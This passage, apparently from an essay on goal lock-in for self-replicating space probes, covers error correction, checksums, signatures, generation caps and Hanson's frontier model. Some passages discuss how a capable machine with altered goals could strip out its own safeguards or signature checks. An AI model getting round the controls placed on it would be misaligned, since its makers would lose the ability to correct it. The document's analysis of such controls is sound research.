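If *ε* is below 1/6, repeated voting brings the error down to a steady level slightly above *ε*. If *ε* is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards one half, and the output is eventually unrelated to the input. Even when *ε* is below 1/6, a machine can't be more reliable than the last part that handles its output. Tripling the equipment at every step also becomes impractical, since a calculation with 160 consecutive steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

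Von Neumann's solution, which he called multiplexing, was to send each bit along a bundle of many wires. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". After every operation, another set of parts shuffles and combines the wires, which moves a bundle that is nearly all on or nearly all off closer to that extreme. One failed part spoils one wire, and the next round of shuffling and combining removes most of the damage.

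For parts that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann estimated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in 2.7% of operations. The malfunction rate falls to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 10,000 wires and 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ with 20,000. His example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it would have to get about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations right, which requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. On the same figures, a hundred billion of these computers would need about 26,000 wires per bundle, less than twice as many, to make only one error among them in eight hours.

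In general, a calculation with *w* operations needs a number of unreliable operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Von Neumann argued for this logarithmic overhead. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made his argument rigorous, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved that a network of noisy parts cannot avoid the logarithmic factor for at least one task, finding out whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) shows that a computer made only of unreliable parts can work reliably on data in a memory also made of unreliable parts.

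Multiplexing with a handful of copies can be enough for modern circuits, because they fail far less often than the parts von Neumann considered. He assumed parts that fail once in 200 operations, which meant multiplexing 14,000 times or more, and he thought this was impractical with the components of 1952.

### A petabyte for a billion years

In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 online posting of the same work, a reader named Trammell pointed out that however much redundancy is used, the data will probably not survive a long enough period. Trammell asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte intact for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. A petabyte is a generous allowance for a probe, since it is about ten times a common estimate of the data needed to record the connections in a human brain.

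Finnveden replied with a worked example that uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory of 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ per byte per month, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. At this rate, a petabyte would have about 120,000 flips a day. The computer stores *N* copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. Engineers call this scrubbing, and it repairs the data before too many errors collect.

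The daily reset means that old errors do not add up. To change a bit permanently, a majority of its copies must flip between one scrub and the next. If *k* is the smallest majority of *N*, the expected number of permanently changed bits is approximately:

*B* × *D* × C(*N*, *k*) × *p*^*k*

Here *B* is the number of bits, 8 × 10¹⁵ for a petabyte, and *D* is the number of days, 3.65 × 10¹¹ for a billion years. C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *N*, and *p* is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The formula does not apply to a single copy, because there is no majority to restore it from.

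| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit changes in a billion years | Changed bits in one petabyte | Changed bits in 10¹¹ petabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | nearly all | nearly all |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 | 10 million |
| 7 | 6.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |

Finnveden calculated how well a petabyte of data would survive with one, three and five copies. With one copy, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without a flip. With three copies, the petabyte still contains errors, whose number Finnveden rounds to a million. With five copies, the petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

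The row for seven copies and the last column are additions to Finnveden's calculations. They apply his method to 10¹¹ probes, roughly one for each star in the galaxy, each storing a petabyte for a billion years. Five copies are not enough at this scale, because about ten million of the probes would end up with a changed bit. With seven copies, the chance that no bit changes in any probe is about 99.95%.

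A probe that replicates once per millennium has to keep its data for only a thousand years, rather than a billion, before passing them on. With seven copies of the data, the chance of an alteration is about 5 × 10⁻²¹ per generation. This is far below 10⁻¹³, the highest chance per generation that would still give the lineage a 99% chance of filling the galaxy without any alteration. It is also so far below Eigen's error threshold that the threshold no longer constrains the design.

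The result does not depend much on the exact error rate. Memory outside Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field is exposed to more radiation, but even if this raised the rate a thousandfold, eleven copies would be enough for all 10¹¹ probes. Finnveden says the choice of a daily scrub is somewhat arbitrary. Scrubbing much more often could interfere with the computer's ordinary work, and errors made during the resets might outnumber those from radiation. Scrubbing less often gives flips more time to coincide. With seven copies, a monthly scrub would make a permanent error about 27,000 times as likely as a daily one, but two more copies would easily make up for that.

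Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts Finnveden and colleagues' argument and concludes that a digital system could keep control "without error in perpetuity". This conclusion is too strong because Trammell's point still holds. On the assumptions in the table, 10¹¹ probes with seven copies would produce their first changed bit after about two trillion years. Nine copies would extend this to more than 10²² years, so a maker can always add enough copies to delay the first change beyond the time the probes will need.

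Formation Research treats this stability as a danger, because bad values would last as long as good ones. It suggests adding random noise to an AI's weights, restarting the system regularly or giving it a limited lifespan. It admits that noise would probably make a system worse at everything. Noise could also alter self-replicating probes in ways that leave some still able to replicate, and these are the mutants that error correction is supposed to prevent. A limited lifespan is safer in this respect, as long as it stops replication too.

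### Errors that affect several copies at once

These tiny probabilities come from multiplying the chances of separate flips, which is valid only if the flips are independent. Suppose one flip in a billion hit a majority of a bit's copies at once, perhaps because they shared a chip or a power supply. A petabyte would then collect about 44 million permanent errors in a billion years, whether it had five copies or fifty. Without these shared failures, five copies would give an expected 0.0001 errors. Probe designers should therefore worry more about what the copies share than about how many there are.

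Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that parts fail independently and with a constant probability. Real parts differ from one another, change with age and respond to their surroundings. He also warned that a machine whose outputs feed back into its inputs may preserve and repeat its errors, which is why his design shuffles the wires after every operation.

Keeping copies far apart protects against many events that could destroy them all at once. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor hitting a computer, after which no code inside that computer can help. Finnveden's answer to Trammell therefore adds backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and the others replace the loss within a day, there is about a 99.96% chance that at least one site is working at all times for a billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each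 of the five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data.

A settled star system has room to keep backups at five separate sites, and Freitas's vaults on the far side of the moon follow the same idea, but in flight all the backups are in one hull. In *Eternity in six hours*, a study of probes that travel directly to other galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate that at 99% of the speed of light, hitting a dust particle of about a billionth of a gram would release as much energy as a grenade. They would send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one arrives. Such a collision destroys the probe along with its data, so the probe leaves no descendants with altered instructions. Finnveden and colleagues similarly point out that people usually notice damage on Earth because something has visibly broken.

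A shared failure is more dangerous if it leaves the probe working. The scrubbing program is an obvious possible source, since it can overwrite every copy. If it miscounts votes under some rare condition, it will write the same wrong bit into all seven copies, and the next probe will inherit both the wrong bit and the faulty program. Adding more copies does not solve this problem, but using separately written programs can help, because they are less likely to contain the same mistake. NASA's Space Shuttle used this method, with four computers running the same flight software and a fifth running a backup written by a different company.

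### Long flights without power

Scrubbing requires power and working electronics. Gács (1986) states that in machines with unreliable parts, stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it. Finnveden assumes a functioning civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. A settled probe with a factory could provide both, but a probe that shuts down for the flight cannot repair anything until it restarts.

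Von Neumann showed what happens to a memory that nobody corrects. After *s* steps, the chance that a bit is still right exceeds one half by an amount proportional to (1 − 2*ε*)^*s*, which shrinks towards zero. Eventually the bit is as likely to be wrong as right. Combining this with Finnveden's error rate and Shannon's formula gives the minimum storage that a sleeping probe would need:

| Time without power | Bits that are wrong at the end | Minimum storage per bit of data |
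|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.0003% | 1.00005 |
| 1 million years | 0.5% | 1.05 |
| 10 million years | 5% | 1.4 |
| 100 million years | 33% | 12 |
| 1 billion years | 49.999% | 4.5 billion |

This error rate is therefore low enough for travel within the galaxy. Kowald's 500-year flights would need almost no redundancy. Even a probe that crossed the galaxy at 1% of the speed of light, without stopping or powering up for ten million years, could recover all its data if it launched with twice as much storage as data.

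After a billion years, however, the data have almost completely turned into noise, and in practice a probe would lose them whatever code its makers chose. Shannon's formula implies that a code could in theory preserve them, but it would need 4.5 billion petabytes of storage for a petabyte of data. In a medium as dense as DNA, this would weigh about 39 kilograms, while Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator, the part of the probe that makes the copies, weighs only 30 grams.

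Their plan includes flights this long, since the most distant galaxies they consider are billions of light-years away. They assume a probe's contents can stay inert for the whole trip, on the grounds that many forms of interstellar travel already require this for shorter periods. But a design that survives 500 years might fail long before a billion, as the table shows for data at a constant error rate.

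One solution is for the probe to wake periodically and correct errors in its memory. Doing this every ten million years would take only about 100 sessions in a billion years, and double storage would again be enough. But the probe's clock, power source and electronics would have to work each time, and no one has built electronics that last ten million years.

The other solution is a medium that barely decays. Finnveden thinks decay is the main challenge for data that nobody touches, because error correction can't help if an entire hard drive loses its magnetism. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a diamond that stores each bit as an atom of carbon-12 or carbon-13. They propose it for its density and consider DNA more plausible, but the diamond might also last well, since neither kind of carbon is radioactive and atoms hardly move inside a cold diamond, though radiation could still knock some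 out of place. Finnveden's error rate is for computer memory, which was not designed to last. If a medium's rate were a thousand times lower, only 0.5% of its bits would be wrong after a billion years, the same as for computer memory after a million.

### What redundancy costs

Trammell also asked whether a civilisation that spent 24/25 of its storage on redundancy would lose out to less careful competitors. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit this way would be a serious handicap, but thought that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would take few resources. He added that errors can also weaken a civilisation, as cancer harms the body it grows in. Random errors might split it into quarrelling factions that a united rival could easily defeat. If so, even a civilisation that did not care about its original values would want to prevent errors.

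Trammell then suggested that a civilisation with no rivals might accept some risk to its values in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden replied that it would have vast resources either way. If its values are easy to satisfy, it can spare the resources for protection. If it always wants more, most of what it wants is far away and in the future, so it has a strong reason to keep its values intact until then. He allowed exceptions for values that put much less weight on the distant future, or that the most likely changes would not affect much.

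The extra copies would add very little to a probe's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg put the storage density of DNA at 9.13 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and cite an experiment that reached about two-thirds of that with 5.27 megabits. At the full density, 25 petabytes weigh about 0.2 milligrams, or 0.0007% of their 30-gram replicator. The equipment for reading and writing DNA would weigh far more, but a probe with a single copy would need it too. Even in 30-terabyte hard drives of about 0.7 kilograms each, 25 petabytes would weigh around 600 kilograms, a little over 0.1% of the 443 tonnes of machinery that Freitas's probe lands.

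The factor of 25 is also higher than necessary. Instead of keeping five full copies, the makers could use a code that spreads the data over ten sites so that any five are enough to rebuild it. This takes twice the original storage rather than five times. With Finnveden's daily loss rate of 0.1% per site, the data would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years, slightly better than with five full copies.

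A power in a hurry to launch would therefore gain very little by leaving out the redundancy. At 100 gigabytes per second, writing the other 24 petabytes takes less than three days, and the makers could do it while they prepared the rest of the probe. They would save far more time by skipping a year of tests.

Some of those tests would check the error correction itself. To be 95% confident that the scrubbing program fails in fewer than one run in a million, the makers need about three million runs without a failure, under conditions as varied as those the probe will meet. The hasty power could store seven copies of every bit, as its careful rival does, but launch with an untested scrubbing program.

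## What checksums, signatures and encryption can guarantee

Error correction repairs damaged data, but a few errors can still get through, and a faulty scrubbing program can corrupt every copy at once. Researchers have proposed further safeguards to stop an altered probe from starting up or multiplying. Freitas and Merkle explain that replicators evolve only if they multiply, pass on their traits and sometimes vary. Checksums, signatures and encryption limit variation, while a cap on the number of generations limits multiplication.

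### Checksums and hashes

Wiley's suggested checksum is a number that a parent probe can calculate from each new copy of the blueprint and compare with the original value. Freitas and Merkle describe this number as an activation key. If it is wrong, construction halts, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

Checking copies is useful even when error correction is very good. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, call an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit desirable for self-replicating machines on the Moon. Freitas's blueprint is 9 × 10¹² bits long, so at that rate about one copy in 110 would contain an error, and a million copies would include about 9,000 altered ones. A parent that checks its copies can discard the faulty ones and replace them.

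An altered copy may still have the right checksum by chance. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so roughly one altered copy in 4.3 billion will pass. If a lineage makes 10¹¹ copies and one in 110 is altered, there is about a one in five chance that at least one altered copy passes. A cryptographic hash is a longer checksum, designed so that nobody can find a second file with the same value. With 256 bits, the chance that a random alteration passes is about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

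With a hash this long, the checking program is the weak point. Suppose the program has 100 critical bits, and a flip in any of them would make it accept every copy. The table uses Finnveden's error rate for ordinary computer memory, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A random alteration passes a 256-bit hash | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |
| A critical bit of the checker changes in a day, with seven copies of the program and daily scrubbing | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
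| A critical bit of the checker changes in a day, with one copy of the program | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Even the well-protected checker is about 10³⁷ times more likely to fail in a day than the hash is to match by chance, and a longer hash would not make the checker fail less often. Bugs in the checker are a bigger worry than random bit flips, because testing it, like testing the scrubbing program, can show only that failures are rare.

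A broken checker is hard to notice because it still accepts good copies. One accidentally repeated line of code made iPhones skip a signature check on secure connections for more than a year before Apple fixed it in 2014. A probe could test for this kind of fault by regularly giving its checker a deliberately damaged file, which the checker should reject.

The checker is also part of what a probe copies. If it breaks and the parent copies it from working memory, all the parent's descendants inherit a checker that accepts everything. With one copy of the checker and one day of exposure per generation, about one probe in 67,000 would have a broken checker at a copying depth of 10,000. Keeping the checker in read-only memory would prevent most of these failures. The offspring could also repeat the check with a separately written program before it starts work.

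A hash checks only data, but machinery can also pass on physical defects. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a faulty robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint has not changed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in DNA. In Kowald's model the tools get steadily worse, but a defect of this kind could persist without weakening the factory, so only measuring the parts would reveal it.

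### The Foresight guideline on encryption

A checksum works only if the probe carries out the check, and a fault can make it skip the check. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, proposed encrypting the blueprint so that an altered copy would be useless even if the probe ran no check. Its guidelines came out of a 1999 workshop on molecular manufacturing and deal with replicators on Earth. The version published in 2000 recommends that a device carrying its own blueprint "should encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". In 2004 the institute reworded the rule to make clear that a copying error destroys the decoded information.

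Ordinary encryption does not always have this effect. With some common methods, changing one bit of the encrypted file changes only one bit of the decoded file. In 1997 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a method that would work, called an all-or-nothing transform:

1. The computer picks a random key and encrypts every block of the blueprint with it.
2. It calculates a number from each encrypted block and combines all these numbers with the key.
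3. It stores the result at the end of the file and erases the key.

To read the blueprint, a probe recalculates the numbers from the encrypted blocks and uses them to recover the key. If even one bit has changed, the probe gets the wrong key, and the whole blueprint decodes into noise. The method uses no secret, so anyone with an undamaged file can decode it.

This would deal with the most worrying case in von Neumann's analysis, a change to the payload that leaves replication intact, because a damaged line in the mission goals would also destroy the instructions for building a probe. Ellery and Eiben cite evidence from Avida, a software world of self-copying programs, that a replicator cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from replicating. They suggest that engineers could design replicators this way.

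Encryption makes the blueprint fragile, because copying errors can turn the whole file into noise. A petabyte blueprint copied no more accurately than DNA would never decode, and the lineage would end with the seed probe. Error correction therefore has to repair the encrypted file before the probe decodes it. At Ellery and Eiben's target error rate, the problem is minor, because only one in 110 copies of Freitas's blueprint would turn into noise, and the parent could make another.

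The blueprint is protected only while it is encrypted. A factory has to decode it to build anything, and an error in the decoded version can spoil the machine it is building. If the factory adapts the design to an unusual ore and then encrypts the new version, any mistakes made in the adaptation are preserved too.

In addition to encryption, the 2000 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines requires that artificial replicators be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. An interstellar probe is designed to replicate in such an environment, so its makers would have to depend on encryption much more heavily than developers who follow the guidelines.

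### Signatures and keys

To check a blueprint against a hash, a probe must store the correct value. A faulty program might alter the blueprint and then replace the stored hash with one that matches. A digital signature can expose this change. The makers keep a private key at home and give every probe a matching public key. They calculate the blueprint's hash and use the private key to turn it into a signature. A probe can verify the signature with the public key but cannot produce a new one, so an altered blueprint fails the check even if the program has also replaced the hash.

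A signature also makes it harder for outsiders to reprogram a probe. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson was most interested in the guidelines' use of encryption to prevent hijacking, and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defence against viruses. But if a probe needs a secret key to read its blueprint, anyone who captures the probe can extract that key. A probe can safely carry a public key because that key only verifies signatures.

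The private key can still be stolen. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The makers can reduce this risk by giving five people a key each and requiring any three of them to sign. If each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a century, the chance that three are stolen is about one in 100,000. Nobody could approve a new blueprint if three keys were lost, and the same arithmetic applies to that risk.

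The mathematics behind the signature must also stay secure for as long as anyone might attack the probes. A large quantum computer could be used to forge most of the signatures in use today, although signatures built entirely from hashes resist all known quantum attacks. Random damage is much easier to guard against than forgery. MD5, a 128-bit hash from 1991, is no longer safe against forgers, but a random error still has only about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of going undetected.

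When a probe adapts its design to local materials, every change invalidates a signature on the whole blueprint. The makers could sign only the goals, the checking program and the limits on replication, and leave the manufacturing instructions open to change. But faults could then build up in the unsigned part, including the machinery meant to carry out the signed goals. If each probe had a private key to approve its own changes, a faulty probe could approve its own faults.

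Even a perfect signature shows only that the key holders approved this exact blueprint. Suppose a power rushes its launch and signs a blueprint with a faulty rule about inhabited worlds. Every descendant probe will verify the signature and apply the rule. If a descendant notices the mistake and writes a better rule, the check will reject the correction. A stronger check therefore preserves an error in the original blueprint more reliably, unless the makers can send a signed update after launch.

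### Probes that can rebuild themselves

Phone makers can enforce signature checks partly because their customers cannot manufacture chips. A self-replicating probe that makes its own computers could build one that omits the signature check and load any blueprint. Encryption would not prevent this either, because a probe has to decrypt the blueprint to use it and could save the decrypted version.

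Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most built-in controls. Jacobstein was thinking of terrorists and other people who might abuse nanotechnology, but a probe whose goals had changed would be in a stronger position, with complete access to its own hardware and centuries to work.

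One answer is to make probes less capable. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) argues that replication needs great skill within narrow limits but not human-level initiative or judgement, and that limiting the probes' intelligence might be desirable. Ellery and Eiben would prevent learning by fixing the weights of their machines' neural networks, but admit that this creates a dilemma. The networks are analogue circuits that vary slightly from one to the next, so a factory has to adjust each one's weights to make it work properly.

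These restrictions conflict with Wiley's hope that an intelligent parent would recognise a dangerous offspring. Locks are a more convincing safeguard against random damage in a limited machine than against a highly intelligent machine that has a reason to remove them.

### Keeping the blueprint at home

In the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle describe, a central computer stores the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out step by step. The constructors hold no blueprint, so they cannot copy a damaged one. Cells work similarly, with DNA in the nucleus supplying instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing by itself, and people can keep direct control of the central computer.

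The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* proposes broadcasting blueprints from Earth to replicators elsewhere in the Solar System. Radio signals take about four hours to reach Neptune, which is manageable for slow industrial work. From Barnard's star, the destination of Freitas's probe, a message to Earth and its reply would take 12 years. If the factory needed 100 such exchanges, one after another, they would take 1,200 years, longer than Freitas allowed for making the first copy. At 1,000 light-years, each exchange would take 2,000 years.

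Sending the plans takes time too. At one megabit per second, Freitas's blueprint would take about 104 days to transmit, and a petabyte would take about 250 years. A faster link would shorten the transmission but not the wait for answers.

A probe could instead set up a central computer in each star system and broadcast to constructors there. That would keep the blueprint out of thousands of machines, so a stray constructor would be harmless. But the central computer would have to send a blueprint to the next star, and that copy could contain any of the usual errors.

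Barlow proposes a compromise in which the probes carry blueprints but need permission to continue. Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth would ask whether to go on. If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would tell the other colonies to build no more replicating probes. This would stop the expansion if humanity died out or lost interest, but not if a probe had lost its instruction to obey, because that probe would still have everything it needed to replicate.

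### Ellery's controls

On the Moon, engineers could also withhold materials. Ellery and Eiben propose a layered defence in which each machine would keep about five copies of its instructions under several layers of error-correcting codes. The machines would also depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth, and on tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central supply at the lunar south pole. Cutting off either supply would stop replication even if the software controls had failed.

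This does not work for a probe that has to find everything it needs at another star. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, accepts that error-correcting codes are the only one of these controls that would suit an interstellar probe. Ellery and Eiben had already acknowledged that such codes may slow evolution without stopping it. They also doubted that engineers could fully control machines that learned or evolved, and warned that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

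Ellery therefore adds a cap on the number of generations, and works out a physical version of the telomere counter. The probe's memory has a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted generation. Before copying, the machine removes one cell from its tail, and its offspring receive the shorter tail. Ellery's account in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* implies that once the tail is gone, further copying cuts into the instructions. Ellery prefers removing a physical cell to changing a number in software because the removal is harder to undo by accident.

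If every machine builds two offspring per generation and keeps reproducing, the population triples each time. It grows to about 1.6 million machines after 13 generations and about 280 billion after 24, which Wiley estimates is enough to reach every star in the galaxy.

Building two offspring creates a weakness, however. Both need tails of the same length, so the machine needs a second counter to signal when to stop building and shorten the tail again. If this counter sticks, the machine can keep producing offspring without shortening its tail further, which Ellery compares to cancer. A machine that built only one offspring per generation would not need the second counter, but the population would only double each time, so reaching 280 billion would take 38 generations instead of 24.

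As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine. If the machine began a third offspring, the virus would disable the neural networks that run it by giving them weights that make them do nothing except output those same weights. Setting all their connections to zero instead might not be permanent, because tiny metal whiskers can grow between components and reconnect them. But the virus and its trigger are also copied in every generation, so they need the same protection as the rest of the blueprint.

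Barlow would also reduce the number of machines that can replicate. Once probes had explored the first million or so star systems, each launch site would send out only about ten complete probes and survey the other nearby stars with simpler craft that cannot replicate. If few of those stars proved interesting enough for a complete probe, the number of full replications would fall by a factor of about 1,000.

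A generation cap, unlike a hash or a signature, also limits a seed error, because the lineage stops when the count runs out, whatever its goals are. But a power that wants to settle the galaxy has to allow enough generations to do so. With Ellery's 24 generations, the hasty power's faulty rule could reach every star before the cap took effect. A cap of five would limit the mistake to 243 machines, but it would also end the expansion near where it began.

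## The view that competition at the frontier favours speed over all other goals

Even if no probe ever departs from its blueprint, the goals at the frontier can change when several lineages compete there, because the fastest reach new stars first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presents an economic model of this process, which predicts that colonists at the frontier will eventually care mainly about staying there and will use up whatever helps them do so.

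### Hanson's model of the frontier

Probes in the model travel between "oases", places such as stars where resources are concentrated. At each oasis a probe grows into a colony, which launches more probes. Hanson calls all of these probes seeds, whether they come from the home system or a colony. Nobody can easily enforce a claim to an empty oasis against rivals moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the first to arrive owns it. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving and that every colony has access to the same designs.

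A colony grows for *s* years and then launches *N* probes, which fly a distance *x* at speed *v*. Dust, cosmic rays and internal failures destroy many of them, so *A* probes must set out for one to arrive on average. Two quantities then describe the lineage:

- The time from one landing to the next is *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*.
- Each colony founds *G* = *N*/*A* new colonies on average, if the target oases are empty.

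The lineage advances a distance *x* every *T* years, so its overall speed is *x*/*T*. The colonists at the leading edge are those whose choices maximise *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more, because their line would die out if *G* were below 1.

If each frontier colony founded more than one new colony on average (*G* > 1), colonists could pull ahead of everyone else by launching a little earlier or aiming a little farther and accepting fewer survivors. Their descendants would then form the new leading edge and could do the same, until *G* fell to 1. At a stable frontier, therefore, an average of one probe per colony founds another colony, whether the colony launches a thousand probes or a trillion.

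Such losses make sturdy probes extremely valuable. If the danger is the same in every light-year, halving it reduces *A* to its square root. A million probes that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough, would then do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

Colonists who spend resources on anything other than expanding quickly launch fewer probes, or launch them later, and fall behind. Those who fall behind would still try to catch up, so few would stay to build lasting civilisations. Colonists would take the resources that support rapid growth and ignore the rest. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Whole regions could be left quiet and mostly unused.

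### When the fastest lineage waits

A race for the frontier does not always reward the earliest launch. Hanson proves that, in two cases, the winning colonists launch only after growth at their oasis has started to slow. The first case is the leading edge when the danger per light-year is constant. The second is a travelling wave, an expansion that has gone on long enough to move outwards without changing shape.

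An example shows why. Suppose probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light, and the number still working falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 20 light-years. If one probe is to survive on average, a colony with *N* probes can aim 20 × ln *N* light-years away. The colony in this table starts slowly, grows tenfold per century for a while and then slows down:

| Years before launch | Probes launched | Distance to the next oasis (light-years) | Overall speed (share of light speed) |
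|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 200 | 106 | 7.8% |
| 400 | 1,000 | 138 | 7.8% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 152 | 7.5% |

Launching after 300 years is slightly better than after 400, although the rounded speeds are the same. A lineage that leaves every oasis after 100 years takes about 1.7 million years to travel 100,000 light-years, while one that waits 300 years takes 1.3 million. Colonies that launch after 100 years have so few probes that they must keep stopping at nearby oases. In general, a colony in this example should wait until its current growth rate has dropped to its average growth rate since landing.

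Hanson applies the result to the home system. If the first colonists already had the preferences that the race would eventually select for, they would stay until economic growth at home slowed. Growth has tended to speed up over human history. A power that rushes to launch its first probe during a boom would therefore be following a poor strategy for the long race, though it might still win the nearest stars.

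A launch delay matters less when the target is farther away. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) calculates when a later, faster probe overtakes an earlier one. A probe launched *d* years later arrives first if *L*/*v*₁ − *L*/*v*₂ is greater than *d*, where *L* is the distance, *v*₁ is the earlier probe's speed and *v*₂ is the later probe's speed. For a target a billion light-years away, a probe already travelling close to the speed of light can make up for a year's delay by flying about one part in a billion faster. Freitas's probe, bound for a star six light-years away at 12% of the speed of light, would have to fly 2% faster to make up for the same delay.

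A year of testing before the first launch delays the lineage by only one year, however many stops follow, whereas inspections at every stop add a delay each time. In the table's example, ten extra years at each oasis would slow the best lineage by 0.7%, and it would cross the galaxy about 9,400 years later. But if the inspections raised the number of working probes by 19%, the colonies could aim farther and would lose no speed. Inspecting a probe's goals brings no such benefit when a probe with altered goals flies and replicates as well as any other. Competition would therefore favour checks on engines and furnaces but work against repeated checks on goals.

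### Where the different goals come from

Selection requires variation, so Hanson assumes that there is enough "diversity or mutability of colonist values", and adds that colonies must be free to act on their differences. Diversity can exist from the start if rivals launch seed probes with different goals, while mutability means that goals change along the way.

Accurate copying prevents differences in goals that arise from copying errors, but not those that arise because makers chose different goals. If one power launched every seed probe and all the copies kept its goals exactly, competition would have no differences in goals to act on. If two powers launched probes, the faster lineage might displace the slower one, but it would still have the goals its maker chose. Selection could not produce a third set of goals better suited to the race than either. With inaccurate copying, however, new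 variants would keep appearing, and probes at the frontier could come to favour speed over all other goals even if no maker wanted this.

Random damage would produce hardly any variants. If each probe kept seven copies of a petabyte blueprint and checked and repaired them daily, 10¹¹ replications would produce only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ altered blueprints. Any variation would have to come from something else, such as a fault shared by all the copies or an AI that changed its goals as it learned.

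In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later account without the equations, Hanson sets out three further conditions. Colonists' "personalities", meaning their goals and habits, must differ enough, pass reliably from parent to offspring, and compete for enough generations. The need for reliable inheritance limits how much copying error the theory can tolerate. Some error creates variety, but if offspring barely resembled their parents, a fast lineage could not pass on the traits that made it fast.

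Coordination could also prevent the race. Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps all colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years, so if they all wanted to expand slowly, they would. The critical period begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send later, better-equipped forces to overrun anyone who breaks the rules. Once its growth slows and enough varied colonists are moving away fast enough, it can no longer catch them. A rogue launch would therefore be easiest to correct early on, which reverses the ordinary worry about haste.

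Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that all these assumptions together will describe at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. The theory is therefore a conditional prediction about part of the future, though he also calls it a best guess.

### Bacteria that get worse at spreading

Bacteria spreading across a laboratory plate face something like a frontier, and they can become slower as they advance. In *Accumulation of deleterious mutations during bacterial range expansions*, Bosshard, Dupanloup and colleagues (2017) let *Escherichia coli* spread over plates of agar, a nutrient jelly, for about 1,650 generations. Strains with a high mutation rate lost some of their ability to grow, while strains with a lower rate did not.

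The explanation is a process called gene surfing. Only the few cells at the edge of a colony have open ground in front of them, and their descendants fill it. A cell with a slightly harmful mutation can be at the edge by luck. Its offspring then take over the next stretch of the edge, while healthier cells remain stuck behind them. In a well-mixed flask, those healthier cells would compete with the mutant directly and usually win.

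In *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions*, Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues (2020) tracked mutations over time in 12 of these lines, which had spread for 39 days. Every three days, the experimenters had taken about a million cells from a random point on the edge of each colony and used them to start a colony on a fresh plate. The team sequenced DNA from different stages and had to discard two contaminated lines.

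The remaining ten lines gained an average of 3.1 mutations a day, or roughly one every 14 generations. Colony size was the measure of success. The radius a colony reached in three days shrank by an average of 95 micrometres per day of the experiment, or about 3.7 millimetres in total. All ten lines ended with smaller colonies than they started with.

Colony size hardly changed in the first 12 days, and the pattern of mutations suggests that helpful mutations were offsetting harmful ones. Many of the early mutations were in genes for the cell's surface and membranes, where changes may help bacteria spread. Colonies then shrank significantly between days 12 and 21. Bosshard and colleagues suggest that the supply of helpful mutations had run low by then. Selection for speed did operate at the edge, but harmful mutations eventually outweighed its effect.

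Luck could also affect which lineages survive at Hanson's frontier. If a colony launches many probes and one survives on average, there is a 37% chance that none survives, however good the design. A better lineage can therefore die out while a worse one survives. The risk shrinks when many widely separated colonies share the same design, because their luck averages out.

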